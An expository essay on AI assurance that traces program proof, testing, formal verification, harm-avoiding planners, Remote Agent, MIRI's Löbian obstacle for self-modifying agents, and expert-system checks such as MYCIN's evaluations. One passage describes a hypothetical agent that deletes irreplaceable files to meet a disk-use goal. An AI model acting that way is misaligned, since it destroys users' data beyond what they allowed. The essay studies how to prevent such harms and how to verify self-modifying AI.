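# From proof to testing as the basis of AI assurance

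## What is assurance, and how does a proof differ from a test?

AI assurance is the work of giving people grounds for confidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in use. The term comes from engineering. NIST, the US standards agency, defines assurance in its glossary entry *security assurance* as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved, and takes this wording from an international standard. The current edition of that standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), also defines what counts as a claim and as evidence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is.

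Assurance is justified confidence in a system. A vendor's reputation or a year without accidents may make people confident, but neither justifies much confidence if the system is about to run somewhere new. Better reasons come mainly from proofs and tests. A proof is a chain of reasoning from stated assumptions to a conclusion about every case those assumptions allow. In a test, somebody runs the system on a chosen input and compares the result with the right one. When people wrote AI programs by hand, many researchers hoped to base their confidence on proof. Most AI systems now learn their behaviour from data, and confidence in them rests mostly on tests.

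Both a proof and a test need a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification means checking the system against its specification. Validation means checking that the system meets the real need, including whether the specification was right to begin with. Barry Boehm (1984) gave the distinction its usual short form in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. As the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes him, the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" Suppose the specification of a hospital drug pump caps the flow at 50 millilitres an hour. If the software never exceeds 50, it passes verification. But if the safe limit for the drug is 5, the pump could still kill patients, and checking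 the software against the specification will not reveal the error.

### Proving a one-line program

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces program proof to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. The notation that most people learn goes back to Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. He wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and R is the result that the programmer wants. Take a program of one line, which adds 1 to x and stores the answer in y:

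x ≥ 0 {y := x + 1} y > 0

The proof works backwards from the goal. Whatever is to be true of y after the assignment must already be true of x + 1 before it, because x + 1 is the value that y receives. So Hoare's axiom of assignment allows anyone to replace y by x + 1 in the goal and use the result as the precondition:

x + 1 > 0 {y := x + 1} y > 0

The remaining step is to show that x ≥ 0 guarantees x + 1 > 0. This is true for the integers of ordinary mathematics, since x + 1 is then at least 1. Another of Hoare's rules lets us replace a weaker precondition with a stronger one, which completes the proof. The proof covers infinitely many values of x without anyone having run the program.

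Proofs about loops also need a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is the equation x = r + y × q, which is true at the start. Each pass lowers r by y and raises y × q by y, so the equation remains true after any number of passes. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so r is the remainder and q is the quotient. Hoare's formal proof is twelve lines long, and he admitted that it was "excessively tedious". It also doesn't show that the loop ever stops. If y is 0, the loop runs forever, but the theorem is still true because it concerns only runs that finish.

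The one-line program has a different problem. Computers store integers in a fixed number of bits. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and on a machine whose arithmetic wraps around, adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. For that input, the precondition x ≥ 0 holds but the postcondition y > 0 fails. Every step of the proof was valid, but the proof was about the mathematical integers, which have no largest member, and the machine's integers do have one.

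Hoare recognised this and, working with non-negative integers only, set out three ways in which a machine might treat overflow. The theorem still holds if the program never completes after an overflow, or if the machine stays at its largest value, which is positive. It fails if the arithmetic wraps round to 0. Hoare's basic axioms hold under all three treatments, so they cannot by themselves justify the step from x ≥ 0 to x + 1 > 0. The programmer has to add an axiom about overflow, and the proof then applies only to machines that obey it. With the stricter precondition 0 ≤ x < 2,147,483,647, the result also holds on the wrapping machine.

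In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave much the same answer to people who doubted proofs because computer arithmetic is imperfect. He argued that we should state the properties a proof relies on and require the machine to have them. He had learned this from a mistake. When he and his colleagues implemented the programming language ALGOL 60, they treated two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last stored digit. Programmers could then no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c, and the team quickly reversed the decision.

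Hoare wanted to prove the compiler (the program that translates code for the machine) and the circuits correct too, so that only "the reliability of the electronics" limited confidence. Critics later argued that the gap between the model and the machine undermines the whole approach.

### What testing can settle

Testing the one-line program on every value of x would find the overflow that the proof missed, because the test runs on the real machine. A 32-bit x has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, and a modern computer can try them all in seconds.

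Testing every input becomes impractical when the program takes a second 32-bit input. There are then 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, roughly 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Dijkstra gave the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing every pair would require 2^54 multiplications at some tens of microseconds each, which would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could say in advance which ones, so it had to get every one right.

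This led to his best-known remark, that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". Taken literally, this is too strong, because trying every input of a small finite set does prove a program correct, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. But Dijkstra's argument was about a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box and can only sample, and it holds up well in that case. If a tester picks a million non-negative values of x at random for the one-line program, the chance of hitting the single value that overflows is about 1 in 2,100.

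*Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) records a NATO conference in Rome where Dijkstra made the remark in person. The American computer scientist Alan Perlis disagreed, holding that much of a program's complexity is spurious and that a number of well-studied test cases would exhaust the problem of testing it. His view has some merit, since a tester who knows that integers overflow will try the largest one first. But that tester is relying on knowledge of how the machine works inside, and Dijkstra's complaint was about testing without it.

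The doubt that tests leave about each part of a program compounds as the program grows. Dijkstra reasoned that if each part is correct with probability p, a program of N parts is correct with a probability of about p^N. If each part is 99 per cent likely to be correct, a program of 100 parts has about a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and one of 1,000 parts has almost no chance.

### Growing the program and its proof together

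Proving a finished program correct is hard, and often impossible because the program is wrong. Dijkstra's alternative was to design the program and its proof together. The idea came partly from a puzzle he gave his colleagues in Amsterdam in 1959, which he recounts in a passage that *The Origins of Formal Methods* reprints. They had to ensure that two programs were never both in a critical stretch of code at once. Their solutions kept failing, but as the failures grew more complicated, he found it harder to produce counterexamples, so he began requiring a proof with every solution. Theodorus Dekker, a numerical mathematician, then asked what kind of argument could meet that requirement, and within a few hours he had designed a working program along with the argument for it.

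In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) turned this into general advice that the programmer should let proof and program "grow hand in hand", first working out what a convincing proof would look like and then writing a program to fit it. He predicted that before the end of the 1970s such methods would yield systems virtually free of bugs, at a few per cent of the usual labour. That did not happen across the industry, but a smaller version of the idea found customers.

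In correctness by construction, engineers build a system step by step and show that each step preserves the specification. The British firm Praxis sold a method under that name, and Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006) reported fifteen years of use in fields including aerospace, defence and finance. Anthony Hall developed the method with colleagues at Praxis, and *Correctness by Construction*, a page on his website, gives the developers' own figure of fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code.

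The US National Security Agency paid for a more controlled trial, in which Praxis rebuilt one part of Tokeneer, a system that checks fingerprints and smartcards before opening the door to a secure room. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes the project. The team wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory, and proved that it had the required security properties. They refined it into a more detailed design, again with proofs, and wrote the core in SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada in which every statement has exactly one meaning. Software tools then checked proofs about the code. The core came to 9,939 lines, and the whole project took 260 person-days. Independent testers found two omissions in the user manual but no defects in the core, and none had been found there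 between delivery and the paper.

This is good evidence that the method works on a small, well-defined job, though staff of the builder and the customer wrote the account. Praxis also tested the code until the tests had exercised every statement and every branch. Proof could not confirm that the Z specification described what the agency wanted. That check, called validation, depends on human judgement, and Barnes and colleagues say that only the customer, or somebody the customer trusts, could make it. In practice, a few people who knew the problem sat down with one person who was fluent in Z.

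### What changes with a trained network

A proof of this kind needs a specification, a program with a precise meaning, and sound rules of inference, which never lead from true statements to a false one. For Tokeneer, these were 100 pages of Z, code written in SPARK, and the rules of logic that the proof tools apply. Neural networks, which underlie most current AI, are a different kind of program.

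A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and multiplies them by other numbers called weights. It adds up the products, applies a simple function such as turning negative totals into zero, and repeats this through many layers. The code for this can be short, but the behaviour depends on the weights. A large network has billions of them, and training sets them, rather than a person choosing each one. A training program runs the network on examples with known answers, called the training data, measures how far off the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. For a language model, the known answer can be the next piece of the text.

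Once training is over, a network's weights are definite numbers, and each multiplication and addition has an exact definition, so the trouble does not lie in the arithmetic or in any vagueness about what the network computes. Computers round the results, but by fixed rules, and a proof can account for both rounding and overflow. The rules of inference are as sound for this program as for any other. The network's size makes proofs hard to complete, sometimes hopelessly so, but that is a practical limit.

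Neural networks usually lack the specification that a proof needs. For a network that detects pedestrians, the specification would be that the output is "pedestrian" for every grid of pixels that shows a pedestrian. A proof would require a definition of "shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, for adults and children, at night, in the rain, and half hidden behind a van, and nobody knows how to write one. Anyone who did could turn it into an ordinary program without training a network. People train networks largely because they can collect examples of what they want but cannot write down a rule for it. They can specify narrower properties, such as that a tiny change to an image must not change the answer, and researchers have proved some of these for particular networks.

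Without a full specification, developers have to use examples instead. They keep some out of training as a held-out test set and use these to estimate the error on new data, because a network can memorise its training examples and score perfectly on them while having learned little of use. If it mislabels 200 of 10,000 held-out images, its estimated error rate is 2 per cent. Researchers in learning theory have tried to support such estimates with theorems known as generalization bounds. Dijkstra criticised a different use of testing, in which a tester looks for bugs in a circuit that must never be wrong. Developers using a held-out test set expect the network to be wrong sometimes and measure how often, on average, but the result does not show which inputs will cause the errors.

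The estimate also depends on the assumption that the data in use will resemble the test data. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. A network trained and tested on X-rays from one hospital may do worse at another, where the scanner is older and the patients are sicker, and nobody could tell this from its original test score. Like the proof that ignored overflow, the estimate holds only under conditions that the real setting may not meet. These conditions are harder to state for the network than for the one-line program, because a programmer can write the program's missing condition as x < 2,147,483,647, while nobody can list every way the next hospital might differ.

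## What did researchers hope to prove about designed AI?

Proof was hardly ever the basis for trusting an AI system. Apart from checks on the rule bases of expert systems and some later proofs about trained networks, there were only a few results on small models and one spacecraft controller, which engineers checked in part and tested at length. Researchers had high hopes for proof because of work on proving programs correct, but that approach was in dispute from the late 1970s.

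### Who reads a program proof?

Ten years after Alan Perlis disagreed with Dijkstra in Rome, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that the verifiers had misunderstood mathematics. On their account, a published proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. Other mathematicians then read it, rework it and build on it, and find mistakes as they do. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. Opinion shifted towards the American result only after a third group reached it too.

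Program proofs get no such attention, because they are long, dull and nearly unreadable. People can only take them on faith or not believe them, so De Millo and colleagues concluded that verification was bound to fail.

The journal printed a batch of replies, many of them delighted. Leslie Lamport, one of the critics in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), compared programmers who only test to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on some diagrams. W. D. Maurer, another critic, argued that people trust compilers without reading their output and could come to trust proof checkers in the same way. He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not cost-effective. Harvey Abramson, who sided with the paper, asked why anyone would believe a verifier that was run on itself and printed "Verified".

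De Millo and colleagues answered that nobody had objective evidence that proof worked even as well as ad hoc testing. That was a fair complaint in 1979. The paper still divides readers. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach* that when an editor at Harvard chose it for a collection of classics, one of the editor's colleagues objected to its polemics.

Machine-checked proof has since answered much of the social objection. A small program called a proof checker tests each step against the rules of logic, so nobody has to read all 20,000 lines. People still have to read the theorem to see what was proved, and trust the checker. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took up Abramson's worry in a draft reply to the critics, McCarthy (1989), *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. He argued that a verifier is a single program, so it may deserve a great deal of human checking. He also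 thought it worthwhile to run the verifier on its own specification, because a bug is unlikely to take the exact form that makes a verifier wrongly approve itself, though the result would not be conclusive.

The evidence that De Millo and colleagues asked for came decades later, from two large pieces of software. The first, CompCert, is a compiler for the programming language C. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France gave it a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and found bugs in all of them, but CompCert's bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. The second, seL4, is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs on a machine may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced in 2009 that they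 had proved its roughly 8,700 lines of C correct against a specification, which took about 20 person-years.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant that the seL4 team used, asked Klein what his team still tests. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) reports that they test code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations outside the proof, speed and timing, how the kernel works with other software, and whether the verified functions do what people expected. He concludes that bugs do not turn up in verified code. The record is good, though it comes from two systems with unusually expert builders.

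### The moon over Greenland

A program can be proved correct and still do the wrong thing, because a proof shows only that the program agrees with its specification. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk to a conference on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) argued that proving the program correct would not have helped. Designers base both the program and the specification on the same model of the world, and in this case the model did not include the moon.

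Smith therefore wanted to replace "correctness" with "relative consistency". He said that logic has a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but no theory of how models relate to the world. He added that simulations fall short for the same reason, since a simulator also runs on a model, and that only use in the real setting tests the model itself. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has since argued similarly, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

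The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988), arguing that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause events in a physical machine. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Two weeks after returning to the 1979 paper in *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification*, Paulson replied to Fetzer that physicists also prove theorems about models, and people have used them to land on the moon. He says Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proof lets us abandon testing completely.

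McCarthy (1981) recalled that in 1960 he had proposed replacing debugging with computer-checked proofs. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, McCarthy (1985) called debugging programs "a mathematical disgrace". In a 1989 draft, he still said the goal of verification was to eliminate tests on cases. But the same draft lists what can go wrong with a verified program, including a faulty machine, a faulty compiler and a specification that misses what the customer wanted.

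McCarthy's paper also contains the most useful reply to Smith. It imagines a program that directs aircraft landings and distinguishes two specifications for it. The first covers inputs and outputs, and requires the program to clear a plane to land only after receiving word that the previous plane has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second requires that the planes land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots who follow instructions. Proving this requires a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave, and the proof is only as good as that theory. McCarthy and Smith largely agree on this point and differ mainly in tone.

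Meanwhile, the software industry had managed without proof. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof* (Hoare, 1996) set out to explain how. It cites a finding that only ten or so of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers came from software errors. Telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code. Hoare credited strict management, design reviews, targeted tests, years of removing bugs from products in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Proof played a small direct part, though he thought its concepts had shaped good practice. He also answered Dijkstra's remark about testing, arguing that a severe test planned before anyone writes the code checks the methods and people that produced the program. If a program passes every such test first time, that is good evidence that the methods are sound.

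### Proofs about small planners

In these years, researchers who wanted proofs about AI were mostly thinking of planners. A planner is a program that takes a goal, a description of the world and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Its rules and steps are explicit, so researchers could try to prove claims about them.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, wanted a planner that could not cause certain harms while obeying an order. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In their example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it deletes irreplaceable files.

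They considered having the agent prove each action harmless in a general logic of time, but rejected this as computationally intractable. Instead they gave the planner a constraint, dont-disturb(C). If condition C holds of an object at the start, it must still hold of that object after every step of the plan. For the files, C is "f is on tape or f still exists". Before the planner adds an action, it works out when the action's effects would make C false. Deleting a file makes "f still exists" false, so the deletion violates the constraint exactly when f is not on tape.

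The planner then has four options. It can ignore the threat if the condition was already false at the start. If the harmful effect occurs only in some circumstances, it can prevent those circumstances. It can make another part of C true, here by backing up the file first, or it can refuse the action and look for another way. If no safe plan exists, it disobeys the order. A weaker constraint, restore(C), requires the agent to tidy up when it finishes, but the user's goal takes priority over it.

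The guarantee is real and takes little computation to enforce, since the time for each check is proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. But it holds only if the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has exactly its predicted effects. Somebody also has to write down each harm in advance. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these limits and called their paper a call to arms.

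In response to the call for agents that learn, Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory wanted agents whose proved properties would still hold after the agents changed their own plans (*Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, 2000). She used model checking, which builds a finite model of a system and searches every state it can reach for a violation of a given property. If the search finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led there. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds for the model.

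Her running example has two planetary rovers and a lander. One rover collects samples and delivers them to the other, which delivers them to the lander. The lander can receive, pause or transmit to Earth. With two states for each rover and three for the lander, there are at most 12 joint states. Her model checker confirmed that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting, and that whenever the first rover delivers, the lander eventually receives something.

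Suppose the transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Gordon proved that this kind of change needs no new check, because both properties hold for every sequence of actions that the old plan allows, and deleting an action only removes sequences. Other changes can create new sequences. For these, she wrote algorithms that recheck only the affected part of the plan, which in one case was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

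This is a proof about a system that learns, which most later work lacks. But the system learns by making small edits to a diagram that a person can read. The rover plans were deliberately simplified illustrations, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA handed control of Deep Space One, a spacecraft about 60 million miles from Earth, to AI software called Remote Agent. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes the software's three parts. A planner turned general goals into detailed activities, an executive issued commands to carry them out, and a diagnosis program monitored the spacecraft's health. If a quick repair failed, the executive requested a new plan from the planner that allowed for the damage.

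The executive ran many tasks at the same time, and testing is weakest on programs that do this. Two tasks can interleave their steps in an enormous number of orders, and a fault may appear in only one of those orders. A tester who runs the program a thousand times may see only the same few, whereas a model checker tries them all, however improbable.

Early in development, a NASA group used the model checker SPIN on part of the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that it found five concurrency errors, meaning faults in how simultaneous tasks interact, and that the developers agreed testing would not have found them. In one of these errors, a task would check whether an event had happened since its last check and, if not, sleep until the next signal. If the event happened after the check but before the task was asleep,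 the task missed the signal and stayed asleep.

The software froze in flight, despite a year of extensive testing. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for the other, a condition called deadlock, because of an unlikely sequence of timing that had never occurred on the ground. Havelund and colleagues found that the error had the same form as one of the five that SPIN had caught, but was in a neighbouring part of the software that their first effort had not covered. A second team, which did not know the cause, quickly located the error with the help of a model checker. Controllers reactivated Remote Agent two days after the freeze, and it met all its objectives.

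The model checker SPIN did better than testing at finding bugs in Remote Agent, but nobody had proved the software correct. The group had translated part of its Lisp code by hand into SPIN's language, leaving out details to keep the search manageable, so even a result with no errors would have covered only that simplified part. Menzies and Pecheur note that when a system has too many states to search, a model checker cannot prove a property but can still find errors. NASA used SPIN in this way, as a very thorough kind of test, and relied mainly on ordinary testing when it decided to fly the spacecraft.

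### Agents that rewrite themselves

The most ambitious hope concerned an AI that redesigns itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wanted to know how such a system could verify that its successor, and each later successor, would keep its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a basic difficulty in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The difficulty is a sharper form of Abramson's question about the self-checking verifier.

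Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action b only if T proves b → G, meaning "if I do b, the goal is met". The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent can establish from the successor's code that the successor will do b only if □(b → G), where □φ means "T proves φ".

To approve the successor, the agent must get from there to b → G itself, and it must do so for every b, because it cannot foresee which actions a cleverer successor will choose. So it needs T to prove

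□(b → G) → (b → G)

for all b. This looks harmless, as it only expresses the belief that what T proves is true. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. An agent that had this general trust in T would therefore be able to prove b → G for every action whatever, including disastrous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

Löb's argument uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". A standard construction in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Within T, assume □ψ. Then T proves ψ, and T also proves that it proves ψ, and from these two it proves φ. So □φ holds, and by the supposition φ holds too. This shows that □ψ implies φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ. T therefore also proves □ψ, and from this it proves φ.

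The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove a weaker one trustworthy. For example, its designers could start from arithmetic, add the principle that whatever arithmetic proves is true, then add the same principle for the enlarged theory, and so on five times. An agent at the fifth level can approve a successor at the fourth, but after five rewrites none of the added principles remain, so the agent can't approve another successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial ways round this, and later work at MIRI tried reasoning with probabilities instead of strict proofs. None of this work produced a working self-modifying system backed by a proof. The obstacle also applies only to agents that insist on proof before they act, a standard human engineers have never met when they replace old software with new.

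In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark made these hopes part of a wider programme covering verification, validity, security and control. They pointed to seL4 as a sign of progress and hoped that engineers could build AI on verified foundations, prove properties of its components, and combine these proofs into guarantees about the whole system. They also named self-modifying systems as a long-term problem, citing the logical difficulty that MIRI had studied.

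The researchers recognized that AI is harder to prove correct than an operating system kernel, because ordinary software runs on a machine its designers know, whereas a robot works in surroundings they know only in part. They suggested proving that the system acts correctly given the information it has, which avoids having to model the real environment. A self-driving car that brakes whenever its cameras detect somebody in the road could pass such a proof and still hit a pedestrian the cameras missed.

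## How were expert systems checked?

In the 1980s, most commercial AI consisted of expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules written with the help of human experts. Nobody had a full specification of good medical advice, so nobody could prove that a medical expert system always gave it. But the rules were much like statements of logic, and other programs could search them for contradictions and gaps.

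The two main parts of an expert system are a rule base, which holds the knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to a case. The engine can work forwards from the facts to their consequences, or backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. Suppose the rules are "if someone is a professor, they have a PhD" and "if someone has a PhD, they are a graduate". If a user enters that Ada is a professor, the engine can use the first rule to add "Ada has a PhD" to its facts, then the second to conclude that she is a graduate. An expert who dislikes the result can change a rule without changing the engine.

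### Four kinds of anomaly

The computer scientist Alun Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, defines four suspicious patterns in a rule base, which he calls anomalies.

The first is redundancy. A rule is redundant if removing it would never change the system's final conclusions. For example, a rule that every professor is a graduate would be redundant, because the two rules about PhDs already imply it.

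A rule base is ambivalent if some possible input leads to conclusions that cannot all be true. Suppose one rule classifies every teaching assistant as staff, and another classifies every teaching assistant enrolled on a course as a student. If the university's experts say nobody can be both, the rules produce contradictory conclusions about any enrolled teaching assistant.

Rules are circular when they form a loop. For example, one rule might conclude that anyone with a degree is a graduate, while another concludes that any graduate has a degree. An inference engine could go round such a loop forever.

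The last anomaly is deficiency, where the system should reach a conclusion for some possible input but doesn't. Suppose one rule withholds penicillin from patients who are allergic to it, and another gives penicillin to patients who have a bacterial infection and no allergy. Neither rule applies to a patient with no allergy and no bacterial infection.

An anomaly in the rules may be harmless. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, point out that a redundant rule may be a deliberate shortcut to save time, and that a loop does no harm if users can enter one of its facts directly. But a redundant rule can also be a symptom of a serious mistake elsewhere. Suppose one rule prescribes a drug for patients with a fever and a rash, and another prescribes it for every patient with a fever. The first rule is redundant, but the fault may be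 that somebody left a condition out of the second. Deleting the first rule would clear the warning, but the system would still prescribe the drug to too many people. So somebody who knows the subject has to look at each anomaly and decide what caused it.

### Programs that checked the rules

The first checking tool was probably the one Stanford researchers built for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on treating cancer patients in clinical trials. The tool gathered all the rules that set one quantity in one context, such as the dose of the drug cytoxan in a particular chemotherapy. It then listed every condition those rules mentioned and drew up a table with a row for each combination of their values (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*).

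The cytoxan dosing rules used three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. These conditions gave eight possible combinations. For one combination, two rules set the same dose. For another, two rules set different doses, and two more combinations had no rule. The checking tool could write out a missing rule in English, with a blank for an expert to fill in the dose.

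While the team was building ONCOCIN, the tool found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also proposed some meaningless rules, because it treated every combination of values as needing a rule. One of these still helped the team see that several of their yes-or-no questions were really different answers to a single question.

In 1985, engineers at the aerospace company Lockheed described a more general tool called CHECK. As *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* explains, it also looked for circular rules and for clauses that led nowhere, and it charted which rules depended on which. Its weakness was that it looked for conflicts between pairs of rules. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, gives an example that such a tool would miss:

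- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

If Q is true, the system concludes both D and not D, although no two of these rules conflict on their own.

Allen Ginsberg's KB-Reducer, which he wrote at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, could find contradictions of this kind because it followed whole chains of rules. For each conclusion, it worked out every smallest set of inputs that would produce it. Together, these sets are the conclusion's label. Preece illustrates the method with four rules in letters, which become easier to follow with medical meanings:

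1. If the patient has a fever or a high white-cell count, there is an infection.
2. If the laboratory grows bacteria from a sample, bacteria are present.
3. If there is an infection and bacteria are present, the infection is bacterial.
4. If there is no bacterial infection and the patient had a vaccination yesterday, there is no infection.

KB-Reducer processes the rules in order of dependence, so that it already has a label for each condition in a rule when it reaches that rule. Rules 1 and 2 use only inputs, so it can read their labels directly from the rules. For rule 3, it combines the labels for "infection" and "bacteria present". For rule 4, it gets the label for "no bacterial infection" by negating the label for "bacterial infection". It treats any input that the user has not supplied as false.

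| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| Infection | fever; *or* high count |
| Bacteria present | growth in the laboratory |
| Bacterial infection | fever and growth; *or* high count and growth |
| No bacterial infection | no fever and no high count; *or* no growth |
| No infection | no fever, no high count and vaccination; *or* no growth and vaccination |

KB-Reducer then compares the labels of conclusions that contradict each other. "Infection" needs only a fever, and "no infection" needs only a vaccination and no growth. A patient could meet all three conditions and get both answers, so KB-Reducer reports a potential contradiction. A human reader could easily miss it, because rules 1 and 4 each look reasonable on their own.

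The method can take a lot of computing. Each input can be true, false or absent in a set, so n inputs allow up to 3^n sets, which is about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Real rule bases had far fewer sets, but one with 570 rules still took ten hours of computing. Boeing used a later version on seven of its own systems and found various faults.

Lockheed had meanwhile started work on EVA, which it hoped would check any expert system in any language. EVA's most useful addition was a way for experts to declare facts about their subject. A purely logical check detects the contradiction between "male" and "not male", but it flags a patient who is male and pregnant only if somebody has declared the two incompatible. By the time of Preece's survey, Lockheed had stopped developing EVA and nobody was using it, largely because it was hard to move to other computers.

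Preece developed his own tool, COVER, at Concordia University in Montreal with Bell Canada. It made the search for missing rules practical by checking only combinations of inputs that the existing rules already connected. COVER could therefore miss a rule that should have connected two inputs if the developers had never thought to connect them. As Preece says, all such tools examine the form of the rules without any information about the real world, so a rule base that consistently sets ten times the right dose would pass every check.

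Rushby also wondered how many deeper problems remained if such crude checks could find so many, though the tools' supporters took the finds as a sign that the tools worked. He cites a comparison of two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. Engineers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checker similar to CHECK found seven problems in them, and the system diagnosed only 10 of 14 simulated failures. For the second system, a program generated 75 rules from a model of how the power supply worked. The checker found no problems, the system diagnosed all 14 failures, and it took half as long to develop. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a good model of the equipment mattered more than a tidy set of rules.

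The checks also worked poorly for many rule languages. The tools treated rules as statements of logic, all true at once, whatever their order. In OPS5 and similar languages, a rule is closer to an instruction. It changes a shared store of facts called working memory, and each change affects which rules can apply next. A program for packing groceries might have the rule "if the current step is packing large items and none are left, make packing medium items the current step". This works as an instruction, but read as a statement of logic it makes both steps current at once. Preece concluded that the logical reading of such languages was too rough for anomaly checks to work very well.

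### MYCIN and the specialists

A rule base can be free of anomalies and still give bad advice, so developers ran the system on cases and asked experts to judge its advice. The best-known trials were of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections.

In two early studies, specialists approved of about 75 per cent of MYCIN's advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* recounts that this disappointed the developers, who had wanted approval from a majority of experts in at least 90 per cent of cases before doctors used the program. But nobody knew how a human doctor would have scored. The specialists also knew they were judging a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard. One objected that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

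Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore hid the source of the advice from the specialists who rated it. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each wrote a prescription for every case from a written summary. The hospital's actual treatments made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a program.

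Specialists were asked whether each of MYCIN's ten prescriptions was equivalent to their own or an acceptable alternative. Of their 80 ratings, 52, or 65 per cent, were "acceptable". The best human score was 62.5 per cent, and the student's was 30 per cent. Rushby later described the 65 per cent as recommendations that experts had judged correct, although the specialists had not been asked whether the prescriptions were correct.

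A lead of two ratings out of 80 is far too small to show that MYCIN was better than the best doctor. The result does show that MYCIN could match specialists on hard cases, which is impressive for a 1970s program. Still, at least half of the specialists rejected its advice in three of the ten cases.

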